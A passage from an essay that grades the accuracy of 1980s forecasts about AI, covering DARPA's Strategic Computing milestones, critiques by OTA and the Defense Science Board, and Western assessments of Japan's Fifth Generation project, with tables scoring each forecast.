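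Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to fund general research and let uses emerge. He thought promising specific applications was largely futile. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, believed he could not sell Kahn's version in Washington, even with the fear of Japan to help. This account comes from the Good Science Project, a science-policy group, which draws on Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's 2002 history of the programme. Cooper wanted target dates to show outsiders what the money was buying, so the milestones were a sales argument as well as a forecast.

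### From a battlefield to a number

The first system was the autonomous land vehicle, a robot scout that would cross up to 50 kilometres of terrain, identify targets and report back. The second was the pilot's associate, which would monitor a fighter's systems, help with tactics and take spoken orders. The third, for battle management, would help the commander of an aircraft-carrier group judge the enemy's intentions, compare possible plans and write orders.

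| System | What DARPA thought it needed | What existed in 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Land vehicle, at up to 60 km/h | 6,500 rules, applied at 7,000 a second | About 2,000 rules, at 50–100 a second |
| Land vehicle's vision | 10–100 billion instructions a second | 30–40 million |
| Pilot's associate | Several thousand rules just to monitor basic flight systems, applied perhaps 100 times faster than before | As above |
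| Battle management | 20,000 rules and 10 billion instructions a second | As above |

DARPA based the vehicle's figures on laboratory experiments, scaling up from their results. One university robot rolled down a corridor, stopping to analyse the scene, and needed 15 minutes of computing for every metre. A person walks a metre in about 0.7 seconds, so a robot moving at that pace would need a computer more than 1,000 times faster. At 60 km/h the factor is 15,000, and open country is much harder to interpret than a corridor. DARPA estimated that its long-range vision goals would need a trillion operations a second. It called this a million-fold improvement, but it also said affordable machines could perform up to 100 million operations a second, which implies a factor of as little as ten thousand.

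Arithmetic like this can establish how fast a computer must be to run a known method, but not whether the method will work outside the laboratory. DARPA thought better computer vision depended mainly on high-level modelling and stored knowledge of objects, and it counted rules because it assumed that programs would reason by applying them.

The dates had an even weaker basis. Clinton Kelly, the DARPA manager who had helped define the three systems, asked experienced vision researchers what benchmarks would be reasonable for the vehicle. He found their answers far too conservative and, as he told Roland and Shiman, "sort of added twenty percent to them". The researchers objected, and the two sides compromised.

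DARPA also estimated the budget from the top down. It expected to need five to ten groups working on applications and ten on the underlying technology, each with at least 100 people. That came to around $150 million a year at the programme's peak and about $600 million over the first five years.

### How the dated milestones fared

The table lists the twelve dated milestones for vision, speech and language, and two for hardware. The years are US fiscal years, which end in September. A milestone counts as correct if any research team had demonstrated the ability by its date or within a year afterwards. This standard is close to the one Kott and Perconti used for military forecasts. A milestone counts as partly correct if a team had demonstrated only part of the ability, or if the demonstration was no more than three years late.

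| Due | Milestone | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Vision: recognise simple terrain and crude objects | The land vehicle followed roads in 1985 | Correct |
| 1988 | Vision: match landmarks to maps in simple terrain | The vehicle crossed country with a map in 1987, but mostly by avoiding obstacles | Partly correct |
| 1990 | Vision: recognise landmarks and obstacles in complex terrain | Not before 2005, a date error of more than +15 | Wrong |
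| 1992 | Vision: carry out reconnaissance in changing surroundings | No machine did this in the 1990s | Wrong |
| 1986 | Speech: 100 words from a known speaker in severe noise | Laboratory programs managed about 100 words of simulated cockpit speech | Correct |
| 1988 | Speech: sentences using 1,000 words, after adapting to the speaker | Carnegie Mellon's program did this in 1987 | Correct |
| 1989 | Speech: 200 words from any speaker in severe noise and high stress | Fighters of the early 2000s still needed recordings of each pilot's voice, a date error of more than +14 | Wrong |
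| 1992 | Speech: sentences using 10,000 words, from any speaker in moderate noise | Programs transcribed sentences read aloud in quiet rooms | Partly correct |
| 1986 | Language: understand some commands and database queries | Navy staff tested such a system in 1986 | Correct |
| 1988 | Language: understand paragraphs of intelligence about air threats | Programs extracted some facts from short Navy messages | Partly correct |
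| 1990 | Language: a planning assistant that converses about the task | Simple laboratory versions appeared in about 1995, a date error of +5 | Wrong |
| 1993 | Language: understand streams of text and explain its analysis | About 2023, a date error of +30 | Wrong |
| 1993 | Hardware: a trillion operations a second | A supercomputer did this in 1996, a date error of +3 | Partly correct |
| 1993 | Hardware: a machine with 1,000 general-purpose processors | One was running at Los Alamos by 1993 | Correct |

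DARPA's forecasts became steadily less accurate as the dates got further away. Of the twelve forecasts for vision, speech and language, all three for 1986 were correct and all three for 1989–90 were wrong. The early milestones were also easier to predict, because laboratories in 1983 were already close to them. Systems that handled typed database queries, for instance, were already on sale.

Speech did best of the three. The Good Science Project points out that managers never had to lower the 10,000-word goal, which is unusual for such a programme. But recognising newspaper sentences read into a microphone in a quiet room is much easier than the task DARPA had set. The Good Science Project also credits IRUS with recognising almost 5,000 spoken words in 1986. That is hard to believe, because Carnegie Mellon's recogniser had only 1,000 words a year later. IRUS was a program for understanding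 English queries, so the figure probably counts words that people could type.

The early success with database queries, which have a limited vocabulary and definite answers, was a poor guide to later progress with language. DARPA wanted a program to retrieve relevant information from intelligence reports, which can be about almost anything, with at least 95 per cent accuracy. In a contest DARPA sponsored in 1991, the best programs found only about half of the required facts in news reports about terrorism.

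### The land vehicle

Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, won the 42-month, $10.6 million contract to build the land vehicle. In May 1985 its vehicle followed a road for about 1,000 metres in about 1,000 seconds, a slow walking pace. The camera guided it for about 85 per cent of the way. For the rest, the software classified the images as unreliable and steered along a path predicted from earlier ones. In November the vehicle travelled at 10 km/h, took a sharp bend and turned round at a junction, without the predicted path as a backup.

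In 1986 the Autonomous Land Vehicle reached 20 km/h on a 10-kilometre track with some obstacles. Its best run was in the summer of 1987, when it planned its own route across open country and drove around gullies, bushes and steep slopes.

The demonstrations made the technology look more reliable than it was. A change in the light or the road surface could make the vehicle behave quite differently from one day to the next. One obstacle-avoidance program worked on the demonstration road but failed in a parking lot. Engineers sometimes spent six months preparing for a single demonstration, which left them little time to try new methods.

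After another demonstration in November 1987, Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon told a review panel that the project was "too much demo-driven". DARPA quietly dropped the milestones and cancelled the project the following April. It had spent more than $13 million on the first phase, and the Army still had no use for the vehicle.

The forecast of a fast robot scout was therefore wrong. The closest later achievement was the 2005 desert race, where the vehicles still followed a route that the organisers had marked with GPS coordinates. DARPA estimated the computing power needed much more accurately, since the combined speed of the winning car's processors was roughly at the bottom of the range DARPA had given for vision.

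A better way to steer came from a side project. Ronald Ohlander, who managed DARPA's vision research, suspected that Martin Marietta was too busy with demonstrations to use the latest work, so DARPA paid Carnegie Mellon to build its own test vehicles, at $1.2 million for the first two. In 1988 Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student there, trained a small neural network to steer using about 1,200 simulated pictures of roads. By 1995 a successor that combined this approach with a model of the road had steered a van 98 per cent of the way across the United States, with a person working the pedals. This was far from scouting a battlefield, but it drew on learning from examples, which DARPA's 1983 plan for vision did not include.

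### The pilot's associate and battle management

The Air Force was keen on the pilot's associate and largely ran the project. The design combined five expert systems for mission planning, aircraft status, situation assessment, tactics and communication with the pilot. In March 1988 Lockheed showed its version in a simulated flight. The system dealt with a stuck fuel valve, made a new mission plan and advised the pilot on evasive action, but it took 180 minutes to do 30 minutes' worth of computing.

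Faster computers would probably close a sixfold gap within a few years, and the planners had allowed for that. Other problems were harder to solve. Each expert system had a separate goal, so the pilot sometimes got conflicting advice, and Lockheed's engineers had to add a way to infer what the pilot was trying to do. The system also could not recognise certain manoeuvres or predict the resulting positions.

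By 1991 it was clear that the pilot's associate would not reach the cockpit. That year, two Air Force officers who worked on it wrote that "the program often needed nonexistent technology to implement the design". They still considered the program useful, because it had shown researchers which problems to work on. The program was partly correct as a forecast, since the assistant worked in a simulator but not in combat aircraft.

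Battle management was the most successful of the military projects. In 1985 engineers installed computers near the operational headquarters of the Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor, and later fed the machines the same live data the headquarters received. Tests of the first expert system began in June 1986. By 1987, according to the Good Science Project, planning tasks that had taken 15 hours took as little as 90 minutes. Naval officers used each prototype and told the developers what to change, so the system addressed the Navy's needs from the start.

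The Navy's system was also much less ambitious than the one in the 1983 plan. DARPA had described a machine that would discuss the battle in spoken English, rank the enemy's likely intentions and revise its own rules after each phase of the fighting. The Navy got faster planning and better monitoring of its ships, but the first version to go to sea could not keep up with events. This forecast was also only partly correct, although the Navy's system was the most useful of the three.

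### Was DART a vindication?

The best-known success of military AI in these years was the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), which was not one of the three demonstrations. Planners used it to schedule the movement of troops, vehicles, food and ammunition from Europe to Saudi Arabia before the 1991 Gulf War. They could edit a very long list of people and cargo and quickly check whether the available ships and aircraft could carry everything on time.

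*Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* repeats a claim that DART alone "reportedly more than offset" all the money DARPA had put into AI research in 30 years. Commerce officials gave no figure for the savings and did not explain what moving the army would have cost without DART. By the early 1990s, the Defense Department was spending about $125 million a year on AI research, most of it through DARPA, so the savings would have to be very large. Moving an army costs billions, so the claim could be true, but it remains unproven.

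Even if that is true, DART does not show that the 1983 forecasts were accurate. It worked from orderly lists of data and did not have to interpret a landscape, a voice or an enemy's behaviour. DARPA deserves some credit for writing in 1983 that the technology behind battle management would also help with logistics. DART is good evidence that military AI research produced something valuable, but an agency can fund worthwhile research and still be badly wrong about when the rest of it will work.

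In *Computer technology* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2003), a review of Roland and Shiman's book, John Alic argues that it would be misleading to call Strategic Computing a failure. The programme mixed research with development, and its goals kept changing. Managers tried at least eight ways of organising it, and after about 1990 it disappeared into a wider government effort on supercomputers and networks. Alic is probably right about the programme as an investment, but the changing goals make it more important to grade the original ones, because Congress had those in front of it when it approved the money.

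### OTA's objection

OTA had doubted Strategic Computing's dates as early as 1985. In *Selected Case Studies in Information Technology Research and Development*, it considered the atomic bomb project and the Moon landings mainly engineering problems, but argued that DARPA's programme needed basic scientific breakthroughs, and that nobody could predict what they would be or when they would come.

Marvin Denicoff, a participant in OTA's workshop, applied this argument to the land vehicle, which would have to deal with camouflaged targets and many kinds of obstacle, and combine information from several senses. He thought this would take major advances in basic AI research, not just work on one narrow application. Even DARPA's Ohlander called some of the goals "extremely ambitious" at the same workshop.

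OTA was right about the vehicle. Martin Marietta did the kind of narrow development Denicoff had warned about, and it produced a program that could not handle a parking lot. OTA was also right about conversation and the understanding of text, which became possible only with methods that hardly anyone was considering in 1985. The Air Force officers' remark about nonexistent technology suggests OTA was also mostly right about the pilot's associate.

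DARPA was right about speech recognition for most of the decade. Statistical training already existed in 1983, and researchers mainly needed more recordings, faster computers and a lot of careful engineering. DARPA was also right that the Navy could soon have useful planning software, and nearly right about parallel computers. OTA's objection was therefore partly correct, but it would have been more useful if it had separated the goals that needed a new idea from those that needed more work on an existing one.

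### Other defence assessments

The Defense Science Board reviewed the same technology in December 1984. Its task force was not fully independent, because Cooper sponsored it and Ohlander was its executive secretary. The chairman, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, had helped create DENDRAL. The task force called DARPA's use of three specific problems "absolutely right", but warned readers not to assume that anyone knew how to give the systems the vision, conversation or understanding of a changing battle that they required.

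It said that a laboratory demonstration might use 100 rules and 10,000 items of data and take a day to respond, while a system that soldiers' lives depended on might need 10,000 rules and ten million items of data and have to respond in a second. The task force added that expert systems had until recently cost about $1,000 per rule. At that price, one system with the 30,000 rules DARPA was aiming for would cost $30 million, a fifth of the programme's planned budget for 1986.

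The task force correctly expected the methods of machine intelligence to take longer to develop than the hardware. But it wrongly predicted that computers of conventional design would reach fundamental limits by 1990. Single processors kept getting much faster until about 2005. Its members disagreed so much about timing that they put many of their views in separate signed appendices, which was more honest than a vague compromise but gave the Pentagon no agreed date to plan around.

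An earlier study for the Army was more cautious than DARPA. In *R&D Plan for Army Applications of AI/Robotics*, Brown, Fowler and colleagues (1982) identified 100 possible uses and examined ten closely. They estimated that the Army could begin developing only four of the ten within a decade, and that two would have to wait until 2000. Those two were probably the armed sentry and the river scout, which they described as long-range projects. They also thought that work could begin at once on simpler versions of four systems: a mine clearer, a tank ammunition handler, a planning aid for brigades and a tool for division commanders to consult data quickly.

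These claims are hard to grade because an army can start developing almost anything if it has the money. The prediction about 2000 at least implies that no finished system would exist before then, which was correct. The claim about simpler versions was also accurate. By the mid-1990s armies had automatic tank loaders, computerised planning aids and databases that answered typed questions, and American soldiers were clearing mines in Bosnia with remote-controlled tanks.

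A 1983 National Research Council study for the Army listed eight candidate projects. The list was advice rather than a forecast, so it gets no accuracy grade.

### The tally

The table adds the three demonstrations and the other assessments to the 14 milestones graded above.

| Source | Forecast | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | A robot vehicle scouts up to 50 km of country at up to 60 km/h | DARPA cancelled the project in 1988 | Wrong |
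| DARPA | An intelligent assistant helps fighter pilots | It worked only in simulation | Partly correct |
| DARPA | A system helps naval commanders to plan and manage battles | It sped up planning but did much less than DARPA intended | Partly correct |
| OTA | The programme needs breakthroughs that nobody can date | True of vision and language, much less so of speech and planning | Partly correct |
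| Defense Science Board | Machine intelligence methods will take longer than hardware | They did | Correct |
| Defense Science Board | Conventional computers reach fundamental limits by 1990 | About 2005, a date error of +15 | Wrong |
| Defense Science Board | Large-scale parallel processing is the likely answer in the 1990s | True of supercomputers; ordinary computers followed in the 2000s | Partly correct |
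| Defense Science Board | Writing the rules "may well" cost more than everything else | "May" fits any outcome | Unscoreable |
| Brown and colleagues | Simpler versions of four systems are possible with existing technology | Similar systems were in use by the mid-1990s | Correct |
| Brown and colleagues | Two of the ten systems must wait until 2000 | Armed robot sentries were still experimental in the 2000s | Correct |
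| Brown and colleagues | The Army can start on only four of the ten within a decade | Starting depends mostly on money | Unscoreable |

Of the 25 forecasts, eight were correct, eight were partly correct, seven were wrong and two could not be scored. All seven wrong forecasts gave dates that were too early. Six of them were DARPA's, and five of those were for machines that had to interpret the outside world or everyday language with little human help.

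## Assessing a foreign rival: Western judgements of Japan

Robert Cooper used fear of Japan to help build support for Strategic Computing in Washington, and British ministers gave the same reason for their own national programme. The assessments behind that fear compared countries, because officials wanted to know which was ahead in machine intelligence and which would be ahead in ten years.

### How officials compared countries

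Western assessments of Japan drew on visits, translated plans, budgets and surveys of specialists at home. Britain sent six people to the Tokyo conference of October 1981, which observers from fourteen other countries also attended. Keliher's London School of Economics thesis on British computing policy lists the six as a civil servant, a banking researcher, a defence scientist and three professors, including Roger Needham, who had written one of the replies to Lighthill. Western readers could also read the 89-page English version of the plan from the Japan Information Processing Development Centre. *Fifth Generation Computing 1984*, by Aleliunas, Burkowski and colleagues, reported to Canada's science ministry on a two-week visit in late 1984.

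Visitors can learn what a laboratory is working on, but their hosts choose most of what they see. Plans are even weaker evidence, because they describe what people hope to build. Hardly anyone knew Japan's budgets, which seem like firmer evidence. When a member of the House of Lords asked in April 1983 what Japan was spending, the minister replied that he had no reliable figures beyond those in the Alvey report, though he was sure the amount was "fairly substantial". The exchange appears in Hansard (1983), the official record of Parliament.

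In *Selected Case Studies in Information Technology Research and Development*, OTA reported that the highest estimate it had found of the project's cost was $1 billion to $1.5 billion over the next eight to ten years. That was 2.4 to 3.6 times the actual cost of about $417 million. Ishikawa calculated the actual cost at 130 yen to the dollar. A dollar bought far more yen in the early 1980s, so converting each year's spending at that year's rate would give a lower total and a larger error. OTA had reason to doubt the estimate, because it also reported that Japan had spent only $27 million on the project in 1984. To reach the estimate, annual spending would have had to rise at once to roughly four to seven times that level and stay there.

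### Feigenbaum against Schwartz

Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford University, a leading developer of expert systems, gave a keynote speech in Tokyo praising the Fifth Generation project. According to Garvey, he then toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about it. In 1983 he and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*. Birss described the book as a "call to arms" in a review titled *Computers that think in Japanese?*

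Feigenbaum and McCorduck argued that knowledge was becoming more important to a nation's wealth than raw materials. They thought Japan, which had few raw materials, had no choice but to dominate computing and build a knowledge industry. If it succeeded, they warned, it would become the world's dominant industrial power, and the United States might end up as "the first great postindustrial agrarian society". They wanted the United States to respond with a large national project. They also expected that building expert systems would dominate computing by the 1990s.

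The argument is weakest where it infers from Japan's need that Japan would succeed. Japan's lack of raw materials gave it a motive to build thinking machines, but no new way to build them. Its record in cars and memory chips was impressive, and Fujitsu had announced an advanced memory chip as early as 1978. But engineers already knew how to make those products and could improve them, while nobody knew how to make a machine that held a conversation.

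Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician and computer scientist at New York University, thought the Japanese goals were unrealistic and the challenge therefore not very serious. The New York Daily News described the disagreement in an April 1983 article, which the blogger rbielak reproduces in *Blast from the past*. Evidence for Schwartz's view came in August 1984, when Fuchi said that the project had drastically cut back its work on vision, speech understanding and translation, according to a New York Times report summarised by Laws (1984) in *Japan's Fifth Generation Project*. Yet that same month, *Artificial Intelligence in Japan* (Robertson, 1984) told business readers that Japanese advances rivalled those of the best American and English laboratories.

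Schwartz was less convincing about the long run. He thought computers that dwarf human intelligence would take "the next couple of centuries" to develop. It is too early to judge that forecast, but after 43 years the timescale looks much too long.

The AI researcher Joseph Weizenbaum attacked the book on different grounds, pointing out that Simon and Newell had made nearly identical claims for American machines a quarter of a century earlier. This was a good reason to be suspicious but not to expect the Japanese to fail, because the same objection would have applied to a plan that was about to work.

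Feigenbaum and Schwartz did agree on one forecast. They thought American research was fragmented, and that unless Americans got organised, the dominant supercomputers and thinking programs of the future would probably be Japanese. Americans did then organise several large programmes, so a strict grader might refuse to score a forecast that depended on their not doing so. But those programmes do not explain why Japan fell short, so the forecast can be scored, and it was wrong. ICOT built its fast inference machine but gave up on its more ambitious goals because they were too hard. Japanese supercomputers topped the world speed rankings for parts of the 1990s and 2000s, but American ones were far more numerous, and the leading AI programs were mostly American.

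Feigenbaum also stood to benefit from the alarm, because he had helped to found companies that sold expert systems and a national project would have brought money to his field. When asked later whether the book had helped to start Strategic Computing, he said it had "a huge influence". That is his own estimate, but Cooper's sales pitch makes some influence likely.

### How the alarm became the Alvey programme

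British researchers had begun looking for a national programme before anyone went to Tokyo. In August 1981 Donald Michie and Robert Kowalski, a specialist in logic programming, were pressing the research council's committees for a special programme in AI. In September, a planning exercise at the council projected a 25 per cent cut in its microelectronics funding over five years. Laurence Clarke, of the electronics company GEC, chaired one of the committees affected. According to Keliher, Clarke and a colleague decided that the best way to fight the cut was to propose something so large that it would need a big increase in funding.

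The Tokyo conference took place the following month, and the delegates came home worried. In January 1982 Clarke chaired a four-day workshop to plan a national programme, which all six members of the Tokyo mission attended. A minister then appointed a committee of senior industrialists and academics (Hansard, 1982) under John Alvey of British Telecom.

The people assessing the threat were therefore often the people who would receive the money. Their worries about British industry were reasonable, since it was losing ground to American and Japanese companies. But nobody in this process had the job of arguing that the Japanese plan might fail.

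The Alvey report described the extent and cohesiveness of the Japanese plan, together with the likely American reaction, as a "major competitive threat". It recommended about £350 million of joint research over five years in four areas: chips, software engineering, human-computer interfaces and "intelligent knowledge based systems", a new name for AI. The government accepted in April 1983 and offered about £200 million. Alvey had wanted the state to pay 90 per cent of the cost of some industrial projects, but ministers limited it to 50 per cent because they thought a company paying only a tenth might do research for its own sake. In the Lords, the Labour and Liberal spokesmen complained that the government had taken eight months to reply and had cut the money, but neither asked whether the Japanese could do what they had promised.

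The threat that Alvey described did not materialise. Machines from the Fifth Generation project took essentially no business from British companies, and neither did the American projects set up to answer it. British companies lost business to ordinary computers and chips instead. The government had said that industry's involvement would ensure that the results were "fully exploited here in Britain", but in 1990 Fujitsu bought 80 per cent of ICL, Britain's main computer maker and a major participant in Alvey.

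The committee's forecast of researcher numbers was better. It expected the British AI research community, about 150 people in 1982, to double in about five years. The plan set aside some $30 million for AI in universities over that time, enough to pay about 200 researchers $30,000 a year each. The forecast was almost certainly correct, because Edinburgh's AI department alone nearly quadrupled its academic staff.

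Britain also got a lasting benefit from the Alvey programme. Policy@Manchester's *To every thing there is a season* (2018), by a member of the team that evaluated Alvey from 1983 to 1990, says it is still the largest initiative of its kind in the country. Treleaven thought the Fifth Generation project's main effect abroad was on how governments organised research, because European companies and universities had previously had little contact. A government could have brought them together without believing that Japan was about to build a thinking machine. While Alvey was still running, a follow-up committee asked for another $1.5 billion, as Stansell reported in *U.K. Panel Seeks $1.5 Billion to Extend Alvey Computer Project*.

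Some programmes of the period were not reactions to Japan. According to Keliher, a European commissioner conceived ESPRIT, the European Community's joint research programme in computing, in 1979, and the final proposal was ready in May 1982, more than a year before DARPA published its plan. The size of DARPA's budget therefore cannot explain ESPRIT's origin, although Garvey writes that it inspired the programme.

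In Washington, OTA quoted Alvey's phrase about a competitive threat but was less alarmed by the project itself. It reported that American experts' views ranged from enthusiastic to sceptical, and concluded that the Japanese were unlikely to achieve all their objectives. This was correct, though few projects with so many objectives achieve them all. OTA could have made a stronger prediction in 1985, because Fuchi had announced the cuts in August 1984.

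### Panels of visiting specialists

The Japanese Technology Evaluation Center (JTEC), at Loyola College in Maryland, made more careful comparisons. The National Science Foundation was its main sponsor, and DARPA and several other agencies contributed. A typical panel had about six American specialists, who each spent about a month on the work over a year. They toured Japanese laboratories and presented their findings to a workshop of critics before publishing. The Foundation wanted judgements of the research itself, because most public studies of foreign technology counted only money, staff and buildings.

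For the *JTEC Panel Report on Machine Translation In Japan*, Carbonell, Rich and colleagues (1992) covered 25 sites in six days in November 1990. They brought their own test passages and persuaded their hosts to interrupt prepared demonstrations and translate the passages, which was a simple way to stop the hosts from choosing all the evidence. They let the hosts comment on a draft, and they put individual names on the chapters because the panel disagreed on several important points.

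The panel found Japan ahead in commercial use, users' acceptance of machine translation, dictionaries and research funding for translation. It found the United States ahead in speech processing and in the variety of its methods and languages. The United States had also led in funding for basic research on language, but that lead was disappearing. Neither country's translations were clearly more accurate, and the panel did not give either country an overall lead. It projected most of these comparisons to the mid or late 1990s, using what it called rough estimates from its members' own knowledge.

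The panel's commercial forecasts were good. It expected Japan to stay ahead in the use of machine translation through the 1990s, and cheap translation programs for home computers sold widely there. It expected American research to produce commercial results only around the turn of the century. In 2002, about two years later than the panel expected, researchers from the University of Southern California, one of the places it had listed, founded Language Weaver to sell statistical translation software. The panel also reported a Japanese target of 2015 for automatic speech-to-speech interpretation, and a rough telephone service arrived in 2012.

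The technical forecasts were weaker. Makoto Nagao of Kyoto University, Japan's best-known researcher in the field, expected a gradual shift to systems based on stored knowledge, and the panel adopted this as a key trend. Researchers turned instead to systems that learned from large collections of translated text. Nagao himself had proposed a method closer to this in 1984, translating by analogy with stored examples.

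Specialists at the panel's final meeting in Japan also agreed that no significant research breakthrough was likely within five years. The forecast was right about the products on sale, which improved slowly, but in 1993 a group at IBM published the mathematics of statistical translation, which became the basis of the free web services of the 2000s. The panel had known about IBM's work and called it promising, so it was closer to being right than its forecast suggests.

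Feigenbaum chaired another JTEC panel, which visited 19 sites in March 1992 and produced *Knowledge-based systems in Japan* (Feigenbaum, 1993). By then he was describing expert systems in ordinary companies. According to the Stanford University News Service, he said that Sekisui was saving about $8 million a year and that Japanese companies had mastered the technology. The savings may well have been real, but the panel could not tell from visits to successful users whether Japan was using expert systems better than the United States, where many large companies had their own success stories. That comparison would have required similar samples of companies from both countries.

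### The Commerce Department's survey

The last big comparison of the period was the *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*. Congress ordered it through the defence authorisation acts for 1991 and 1993, which required the Defense and Commerce Departments to report to the Armed Services Committees on technologies essential to both weapons and commercial competition. A Commerce office that dealt with industrial resources sent out a questionnaire and consulted experts, and another office contributed a section on foreign countries.

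The questionnaire asked companies and universities how the United States stood internationally.

| Answer | Companies | Universities | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Leading, but losing ground in some areas | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Leading, but losing ground in most areas | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Lead eroding, behind in some areas | 17 | 13 | 30 |
| Lead eroding, behind in more and more areas | 3 | 3 | 6 |
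| All answers | 34 | 22 | 56 |

Commerce officials concluded that the United States led the world in nearly all aspects of AI but was losing its lead. They blamed falling defence budgets and the slow move from research to products. Respondents said the country was behind Japan in nearly all aspects of fuzzy logic, behind Europe in forming research consortia, and "significantly behind the rest of the world" in commercialising AI.

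The finding about erosion is hard to reconcile with the department's own estimate that the American market was about twice the size of all the others combined. Officials tried to explain the discrepancy by saying that other countries were adopting AI faster, but they gave no earlier market figures for those countries from which to measure a rate of adoption. Their final finding was that statistics on AI were too poor to support informed policy, and that problem also applies to the finding about erosion.

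The fuzzy logic example was accurate. Japanese companies had put fuzzy logic into camcorders, washing machines and lifts while most Americans ignored it. But it mattered little to the later development of AI, so Japan's lead in it was a poor guide to the country's general position in AI.

The erosion claim was wrong as a forecast, because the American lead over Japan and Western Europe was not clearly smaller ten years later. By 2004 American internet companies were using machine learning on a scale that no Japanese or European company matched. In 2026 the closest rival is China, which does not appear in the department's findings.

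Officials also predicted that business would not pay for enough basic AI research, or form consortia, without federal involvement. In 1993 the federal government paid for about three-quarters of American AI research, and vendors could not afford to take over. Four publicly traded AI companies had lost $106 million on sales of $473 million over six years. The prediction was broadly right about university research for about two decades, as it continued to depend on public money. It then failed badly, as technology companies hired many of the leading researchers from the early 2010s and researchers at Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017. It is fair to grade the prediction as partly correct, because the department gave no date and did not define "enough".

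The department was more perceptive about neural networks than OTA had been. It expected them to grow fast over the next decade and "perhaps overtake" rule-based systems. It was right about the growth, since banks were using neural networks to screen most American credit-card accounts for fraud by about 2000. The prediction about overtaking rule-based systems is too hedged to score, though neural networks did so decisively, mostly after 2012.

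Officials also expected defence to remain the main user of AI "for the foreseeable future", which was partly correct. The Pentagon remained the largest user within the federal government. But in the economy as a whole, search engines, banks and online shops had probably passed it by the mid-2000s, and many of the most important new applications started with them.

### Could respondents report a secure lead?

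Respondents could choose a first answer that said simply that the United States was leading, and five of the 56 did. The other four answers all described the United States losing ground, and none described a growing lead. Random choices would have indicated decline 80 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent in the actual responses, so the available answers accounted for a good part of the striking result.

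They also had little reason to choose the first answer. Universities got about 80 per cent of their research money from the federal government and companies about 75 per cent, and both groups told the department that this support should continue. Reporting a secure lead would have weakened their case for continued support, and so would reporting a hopeless position, because Congress might not want to pay for a lost race. The most useful thing to report was a valuable but shrinking lead, and more than half of the respondents answered that the lead was eroding and the country was already behind in some areas.

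They may have sincerely overrated the competition, because specialists see their rivals' best work at conferences but know their own laboratories' problems in detail. People with a stake in the outcome can still give a balanced answer. The members of the JTEC translation panel worked in the field and might have gained from more American funding, yet they listed several American leads, probably because they had to compare the countries one feature at a time.

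The department could easily have reduced the problem by offering as many answers describing gains as losses, and by putting the same questions to buyers of AI systems and to specialists in Japan and Europe. If American and Japanese researchers had each reported that their own country was falling behind, their answers would have been better evidence of how researchers seek funding than of which country was ahead.

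### The tally

| Source | Forecast | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feigenbaum and Schwartz | Unless the US organises, the dominant supercomputers and thinking programs will probably be Japanese | They were mostly American | Wrong |
| Feigenbaum | Building expert systems will dominate computing by the 1990s | It stayed a small part of computing | Wrong |
| Feigenbaum | Programs that interview experts and extract their knowledge will take many years | They did | Correct |
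| Schwartz | Japan's goals are unrealistic | The project dropped or missed the hardest ones | Correct |
| Schwartz | Machines that dwarf human intelligence will take a couple of centuries | The period has not ended | Unscoreable |
| Alvey Committee | Japan's plan and the American reaction are a major competitive threat | Ordinary computers and chips did the damage | Wrong |
| Alvey Committee | Britain's AI research community will double in about five years | It almost certainly did | Correct |
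| British government | British industry will fully exploit the programme's results | Much of the industry shrank or passed to foreign owners | Wrong |
| OTA | The Fifth Generation project is unlikely to meet all its objectives | It did not | Correct |
| OTA | The project may cost up to $1–1.5 billion | About $0.4 billion | Wrong |
| Carbonell and colleagues | No significant breakthrough in translation research within five years | Products improved slowly, but IBM's method was a breakthrough | Partly correct |
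| Carbonell and colleagues | Translation systems will be more accurate and more widely used in five years | They were | Correct |
| Carbonell and colleagues | Translation will shift towards stored knowledge | It shifted towards statistics | Wrong |
| Carbonell and colleagues | Japan will keep its lead in commercial translation through the 1990s | It did | Correct |
| Carbonell and colleagues | American research will pay off commercially around 2000 | 2002, a date error of +2 | Correct |
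| Carbonell and colleagues | Automatic speech-to-speech interpretation in 2015 | 2012 for a rough service, a date error of −3 | Correct |
| Commerce Department | The American lead is eroding | It grew over the next decade | Wrong |
| Commerce Department | Business will not fund enough basic research | True until about the early 2010s | Partly correct |
| Commerce Department | Neural networks will grow fast over the next decade | They spread widely in banking | Correct |
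| Commerce Department | Neural networks will "perhaps" overtake rule-based systems | "Perhaps" fits any outcome | Unscoreable |
| Commerce Department | Defence will remain the main user | True within government, not in the whole economy | Partly correct |
| Commerce Department | AI vendors' finances should improve within a few years | Some neural-network companies prospered; most expert-system vendors were sold or changed business | Partly correct |

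Of the 22 forecasts, nine were correct, four were partly correct, seven were wrong and two could not be scored. The broad warnings about national decline, from Feigenbaum and Schwartz, the Alvey Committee and the Commerce Department, were all wrong. The only correct forecast that Japan would stay ahead was about a single product that Japanese companies were already selling.

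## Assumptions and incentives behind good and bad calls

Self-interest may explain some, but not all, of the mistakes made by those who warned that Japan was overtaking the West in AI, most of whom stood to gain from a large response. OTA had no programme to promote, yet it expected AI to need special symbol-processing machines, much as Japan's planners did. This shared belief about how AI would work affected their forecasts at least as much as money did.

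### Knowledge written by hand

Most assessors expected AI to improve as people wrote down more knowledge and engineers built special machines to process it. DARPA measured its military systems in rules, Japan's planners designed processors for logic, and Britain's Alvey programme renamed AI "intelligent knowledge based systems". *Expert Systems* (Letendre, 1985), an assessment for Canada's federal industry department, covered only that kind of program.

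Government assessors discussed learning, but they usually pictured a program that would revise its own rules, as DARPA did for naval planning. *Selected Case Studies* listed learning from experience as a goal of AI but explained that the methods of 1985 could not support a changing set of rules. OTA called machines that could adapt to conditions their designers had not foreseen "speculative". As late as 1994, *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* listed machine learning as one of more than a dozen research areas, alongside planning and search, although Commerce officials expected neural networks to grow.

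Hardly anyone considered what programs might do by learning from data as computing got cheaper. OTA noticed that memory prices were falling steeply and correctly concluded that programs could finally hold enough knowledge to deal with real problems, but people still had to write that knowledge down.

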